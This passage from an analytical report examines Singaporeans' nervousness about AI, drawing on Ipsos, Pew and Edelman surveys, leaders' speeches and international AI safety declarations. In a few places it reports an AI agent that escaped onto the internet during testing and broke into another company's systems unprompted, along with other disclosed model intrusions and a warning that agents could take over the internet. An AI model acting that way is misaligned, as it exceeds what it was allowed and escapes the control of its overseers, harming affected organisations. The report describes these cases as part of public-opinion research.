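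Indonesians may also be less calm than they appear in Ipsos' survey. In Pew's nationally representative sample, 32% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, close to the 25-country median of 34%. Only 14% were more excited than concerned, and 49% felt both equally. Pew asked a different question, but its sample included the rural and poorer people whom online panels tend to miss. Singaporeans may therefore appear more nervous than Indonesians partly because of who was in Ipsos' panel.

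**Respectable worry** fits Singapore well but does not easily explain Thailand, where the government has no AI safety institute and has done much less public work on AI risk, yet people are just as nervous. The timing also weakens the account, because more than half of Singaporeans were already nervous in 2023, before the government set up its institute or hosted the meeting behind the Singapore Consensus. Between 2023 and 2026, the nervous share rose by 5 points in Singapore and by 4 in Thailand. Thais could be nervous for other reasons. The account also depends on what officials tell the public, which measures of trust and capacity cannot show.

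**General trust** has the best support. In 2024, 77% of Singaporeans trusted the government to do what is right, close to the 81% who trusted it to regulate AI in 2025. ETHOS's *More than a Feeling* (2025), an article from Singapore's Civil Service College, reports trust in government of 70% in 2019 and 76% in 2022, so it was already high before chatbots became popular. Poushter and colleagues also find that in most countries, supporters of the governing party are more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats, although both groups live under the same rules.

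In Pew's survey, 43% of Indonesians had heard nothing at all about AI, but 74% trusted their country to regulate it. At least 17% therefore trusted their country to regulate something they had never heard of. Their answers can only reflect what they think of the government in general, or a wish to be polite.

Edelman's figures complicate this account a little. Its Trust Index averages trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations.

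| Edelman Trust Index | Singapore | Malaysia | Indonesia | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 65 | 66 | 76 | 66 |
| 2026 | 64 | 71 | 73 | 65 |

The Star's *Malaysia seventh most trusted nation, says survey* (2026) dates the fieldwork for the 2026 figures to October and November 2025. Singapore has the lowest index of the four in both years, but the highest trust in government on AI, at 81%. That is 16 points above its 2025 index, mostly because Singaporeans trust their government more than other institutions. In 2024, trust in government was 10 points above the country's index, which accounts for 10 of the 16 points. The remaining 6 could come from the different wording, or from real confidence in how the government handles AI.

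That extra confidence is probably modest, because half of Singaporeans doubted that regulators understood new technology. If Edelman put both questions to everyone, at least 27% trusted the government to do what is right but thought regulators lacked the necessary understanding. These people may expect the government to mean well, to learn quickly or to hire people who know more.

If trust is mostly general, high trust and high nervousness can coexist. But trust would then do little to explain why Singaporeans find AI less exciting than their neighbours do.

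## Does elite framing explain it?

Elite framing probably doesn't explain why Singaporeans are less excited about AI than their neighbours. Most of that gap already existed in 2023, before Singapore's leaders talked much about losing control of AI. Their statements about jobs may have made people gloomier about work, but the timing fits other causes just as well.

### What the prime minister told Singaporeans

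The National Day Rally is one of Singapore's most important annual political speeches. In *National Day Rally 2026*, delivered on 23 August, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong (2026) devoted a section to technology. He began with the benefits, citing a couple who use AI agents for routine work at their small events company and AI that helps radiologists find breast cancers that are hard to see in dense tissue.

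Wong then turned to jobs. Singapore is testing driverless vehicles, which worry many people who drive for a living. He promised that adoption would not outpace the government's ability to retrain and support these drivers.

"Jobs are not the only concern," Wong went on. He described an AI agent that escaped onto the internet while OpenAI was testing it and broke into another company's systems, although nobody had told it to. He called such developments "unsettling" and promised that people would always remain in control.

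Loss of control therefore appears in the speech, but in a mild form. Wong chose an incident that had already happened, and in this part of the speech he didn't mention extinction, biological weapons or AI systems that people could never bring back under control. The passage on AI agents makes up only about a seventh of what he said about technology.

Wong moved straight from AI agents to social media, whose harms, he said, had become clear only over time. One in six people aged 10 to 24 in Singapore shows signs of problematic use. He announced stricter age checks by the platforms, but for AI agents he offered only general promises of safeguards and international cooperation. Listeners could easily have come away thinking more about teenagers' social media use than about runaway AI.

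### Teo's comparison with aviation

Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, compared AI safety to aviation safety in a LinkedIn post on 17 September. She argued that thousands of standards and regulations keep air passengers safe, and that people would not board planes without them. AI will need "similar set-ups" in time, she wrote, and Singapore should build safeguards as it adopts AI (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). She also sees trust as central to making Singapore a vibrant AI hub (AsiaOne, 2026, *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*).

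The comparison presents AI as dangerous but manageable. Taken literally, it also implies much stricter rules than Singapore has now, because airlines must follow safety regulations, while Singapore's AI frameworks are voluntary. Teo avoided this tension by presenting stricter rules as something for the future.

Aviation is a weaker guide to catastrophic risk. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied many accidents that each harmed a limited number of people. A lasting loss of control over AI might leave no one able to apply the lessons. Wong's October proposal for countries to share information about near misses would help if these smaller failures resembled a catastrophic one.

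Neither news report quotes Teo on loss of control. Lee adds as background that AI developers increasingly warn of losing control, which could lead to large cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Lee also covers a 12 September essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wanted companies to slow down. Amodei warned that AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Readers of Lee's article therefore got a more frightening account of AI than Teo's own.

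### The message changes with the audience

In March, Teo had given parliament a different warning, that Singapore would fall behind other countries if it moved too slowly. She opened *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026* (Teo, 2026) in Mandarin, describing how her 83-year-old mother bought clothes online for the new year. Teo was afraid her mother would be cheated, but her mother planned to pay only after seeing the clothes. Teo argued that, with the right help, people can benefit from technology without being experts. She acknowledged that some citizens feared they couldn't keep up with AI, and said that she had felt the same.

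The table compares this speech with four later statements.

| Speaker, 2026 | Audience | Risks named | Does human control appear? | Link to adoption or jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teo, 2 March | Parliament (Mandarin opening) | Scams, falling behind | No | People need help to benefit from AI |
| Wong, 23 August | The nation | Job loss, AI agents that exceed their task | Yes | Adoption should not outpace support for workers |
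| Teo, 17 September | LinkedIn users | Safeguards that lag behind AI | Not in the two news reports | Trust allows wider use |
| Wong, 22 September | Social media users | Increasingly powerful AI | Yes | AI should benefit the country and its people |
| Balakrishnan, 26 September | United Nations | Autonomous systems | Indirectly | Governments also want the economic benefits |

The fourth row comes from AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026), and the fifth, on foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan, comes from IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). Human control appears more in the later statements, which came after several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. But five statements are a small selection, and other speeches could change this pattern.

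All five statements also leave room for more AI. Garekar reports that Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to ask for a pause and would rather create institutions that set safeguards and standards. In October he called for common guardrails "so that we can accelerate the pace of technology", according to CNA's *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact* (2026). Amodei and Balakrishnan both wanted safeguards that September, but Balakrishnan did not expect the safeguards to get the time to catch up that Amodei wanted.

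This framing could produce the attitude Ipsos found among some Singaporeans, who think AI is worth having but don't find it exciting. People who hear that their country must adopt AI or fall behind may accept it as a necessity. But leaders elsewhere in the region also warn about falling behind, so this message may not be specific to Singapore.

### Do the neighbours' leaders talk about AI differently?

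The AI plans of Singapore's larger neighbours concentrate on development. Indonesia's 2020 national strategy prioritises health, public administration, education, food security and cities. In its five-year plan of July 2025, Malaysia's government set out to make the country an "AI nation" by 2030. Thailand's strategy for 2022 to 2027 focuses on the economy and quality of life. In December 2024, Vietnam's Communist Party set a target of ranking among Southeast Asia's top three countries for AI research and development by 2030.

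These plans are weak evidence of what leaders think about catastrophe, because governments write them to promote growth. Singapore's own AI strategy has similar goals. Vietnam's AI law includes human control of AI systems among its principles, so such language is not unique to Wong.

International statements allow a fairer comparison, because each government either signed the same text or didn't. Four of them deal with frontier AI. The Bletchley Declaration, from a British summit in November 2023, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In May 2024, ministers in Seoul agreed a statement that covered AI systems able to evade human oversight. The call for control of frontier AI followed in September 2026, and a declaration in Paris that November names loss of control directly. The last column of the table gives the share of people in each country who told Ipsos in 2026 that AI makes them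 nervous.

| Country | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Call for control, 2026 | Paris, 2026 | Nervous, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Signed | Signed | Signed | No | 58 |
| Indonesia | Signed | Signed | Not at launch | No | 43 |
| Philippines | Signed | Signed | Not at launch | No | – |
| Malaysia | No | No | Not at launch | No | 53 |
| Thailand | No | No | Not at launch | No | 61 |
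| Vietnam | No | No | Not at launch | No | – |

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Indonesia among the 2024 signatories. The Finnish president's list for the 2026 call has 20 countries and the European Commission, and Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country on it. The call remained open to others, and AsiaOne counted 22 countries by late October.

How nervous a country's public is about AI doesn't match how often its government has signed warnings about it. Indonesia's government twice signed warnings about frontier AI, but Indonesians are the least nervous of the four publics that Ipsos surveys. Thailand's government signed none of the four texts, and Thais are the most nervous. Either official warnings have little effect on the public, or signing a statement abroad is a poor measure of what people hear at home. The second explanation is quite likely, since few people read diplomatic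 declarations.

Signing also depends on who organised the meeting and whom they invited. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Only five of the 20 countries behind the September call are among those governments, and Germany and Australia are missing as well as Singapore. Singapore's absence therefore doesn't suggest that it had changed its mind about human control.

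Three weeks later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international action to keep AI under human control. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him as saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". Singapore had apparently not responded in public by 5 December, but that was only five days later, and Wong had already endorsed the same principle in September.

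Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, worries more practically about weak government than about dangerous AI. In Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, a summary of an international discussion, he argues that rules have no practical effect unless a dedicated agency enforces them. He also wants ASEAN to have institutions that can sustain its work on AI. His concern makes sense for a country that was still preparing its first AI law, and it would apply to frontier AI as much as to scams.

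### What people read in the news

People can still read about frontier AI when their leaders say little about it. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, told Indonesian readers that AI could outpace people's ability to control it. But The Jakarta Post is an English-language paper with a small audience, and one article can't show how often Indonesians come across this idea.

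Measuring how the news presents AI takes a content analysis, in which researchers sort a large sample of articles by whether they describe it as, for example, a source of growth, a threat to jobs or a danger to human control. The articles would have to come from the same months in each country and include the languages most people read. With 400 articles per country, researchers could just detect a difference between 10% and 15% in the share that mention loss of control. They should also count news agency reports separately. If newspapers in Singapore and Jakarta print the same AFP story, their coverage will look similar even if their own journalists write about AI very differently.

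### Are the leaders talking to citizens at all?

Some of what Singapore's leaders say about AI safety seems to be aimed at foreign governments and companies. Singapore depends on technology from both the United States and China, and either could restrict its access. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI*, Teo called it very important for Singapore to remain a "trusted node", a place that others trust with their technology. A reputation for careful AI governance helps Singapore keep that trust.

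It may also help attract investors. When Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, attended the Bletchley summit by video in November 2023, he said countries needed to work together on frontier AI and its safeguards. EDB (2023), the government's investment promotion agency, published an account of his remarks on its website. Teo addressed another specialised audience in May 2026, when she opened the scientific meeting behind the second Singapore Consensus. Few ordinary Singaporeans are likely to have followed either event closely.

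For the years before the August 2026 rally, the evidence fits fairly well with the idea that Singapore's talk of frontier AI was mainly for outsiders. At the rally, Wong told the whole country about the escaped AI agent, which makes it harder to argue that the public's views had little to do with why leaders discussed loss of control.

### Did the framing come before the attitudes?

Framing can cause an attitude only if it comes first. Ipsos says that almost all of the worldwide rise in nervousness about AI came between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and the first Singapore Consensus came two years after the second. In Singapore, 53% were already nervous in mid-2023, months before Lee attended the Bletchley summit.

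The same is true of excitement. The share of people in Singapore who were excited was 11 points below the average of Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand in 2023, and 14 points below it in 2026. Most of the gap therefore existed before Singapore opened its AI safety institute or hosted the meetings on research priorities.

Framing since then could still have widened the gap. We can test this by comparing the change in Singapore with the average change in the three neighbours, which removes any trend all four share.

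| Change in percentage points | Singapore | Neighbours' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited, 2023 to 2026 | −4 | −1.7 | −2.3 |
| Nervous, 2023 to 2026 | +5 | −1 | +6 |
| Job market will be better, 2025 to 2026 | −14 | −6.7 | −7.3 |

If each survey is accurate to within 5 points, the margin of error on these differences is about 8 points, and none of the three exceeds it. Nervousness and pessimism about jobs may have grown more in Singapore than in its neighbours, but the differences could be due to chance.

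The speeches of August and September 2026 can't have affected any of these figures, because Ipsos finished its 2026 survey in early April. If Wong's story about the escaped agent worried Singaporeans, the next survey should show nervousness rising more in Singapore than in Malaysia or Thailand. Even then, Singaporeans might be reacting to the incident itself, which was international news.

The case that elite framing affects opinion is strongest on jobs. In his rally speech of August 2025, Wong listed new technologies among the threats to workers, along with American tariffs and the rivalry between the United States and China. The Star's *Singapore prioritises jobs amid a fragmenting world and the rise of AI* (2025) reports that he made jobs for citizens the government's top priority. Singaporeans' hopes for the job market fell sharply between Ipsos' 2025 and 2026 surveys, and the speech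 came between the two.

However, hopes also fell by 10 points in Indonesia, where hardly anyone would have heard the speech. AI agents improved quickly that year, and workers could see for themselves what they could do. Leaders may also have been following public opinion. Teo told parliament in March 2026 that several members had raised AI's drawbacks and that some citizens feared falling behind. Politicians who hear such worries from voters will naturally talk about them, which may reinforce the worries.

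An older and broader kind of framing is harder to test. Singapore's leaders have long told citizens that a small country can't take its survival for granted, and Wong opened his 2026 rally by describing a world "more contested, more unstable and more dangerous than before". People who grew up with this message might be somewhat wary of any disruptive technology. The message predates every AI survey, so this explanation can't be ruled out on timing. But there is little evidence for it, and South Koreans, who also live with a serious security threat, are among the most enthusiastic about AI.

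An experiment would separate the effect of framing from that of events. Researchers could show Wong's passage on the escaped agent to half of a sample and a neutral text to the other half, then ask everyone how they feel about AI. About 800 people in each half would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points on the difference. If the text had a similar effect in Singapore and Malaysia, differences in what leaders say could produce differences in attitudes, though the effect of one text might fade within days.

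### Does official reassurance persuade people?

Singapore's leaders have tried to reassure workers as well as warn them. On 26 February 2026 Wong told parliament that growth from AI would also benefit workers, which The Next Web's *Lawrence Wong holds the line* (2026) summarises as a promise of no "jobless growth". Ipsos began its survey about three weeks later and found that only 25% of Singaporeans expected AI to improve the job market. The promise clearly hadn't made most people hopeful, although they might have been even less hopeful without it.

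A survey after the 2026 rally gives a similar impression. AsiaOne's *Nearly 5 in 10 uncertain that workers will be protected* (2026) reports a poll of 1,258 people that ran from 25 August to 7 September. The poll began two days after Wong promised that every worker would share in Singapore's progress, and 47% of respondents were only slightly confident, or not confident at all, that the government could protect workers and manage job disruption from new technology.

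This doesn't show that the speech failed to persuade anyone, because AsiaOne has no comparable figure from before the rally. If 55% had lacked confidence in early August, the speech may have worked well, and if 40% had, it may have backfired. The poll also covered only AsiaOne's own audience, who may differ from Singaporeans in general.

The poll also seems to conflict with Blackbox Research's finding, from earlier in 2026, that 64% of Singaporeans trusted the government to support workers through the transition to AI, but the questions were different. AsiaOne asked about the government's *ability* to protect workers, which depends partly on how quickly AI improves and what foreign companies do. Someone can trust the government to offer retraining and still doubt that it will lead to a good job.

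People earning at least S$8,000 a month, the unemployed and those aged 25 to 54 were all more likely than average to lack confidence. The result for high earners is surprising because richer Singaporeans are generally more supportive of AI. They may like the technology but see little in the government's promises for people like them. Wong gave his most detailed assurance to taxi and private-hire drivers. A bank analyst who fears for her job may not expect a retraining scheme to replace her salary.
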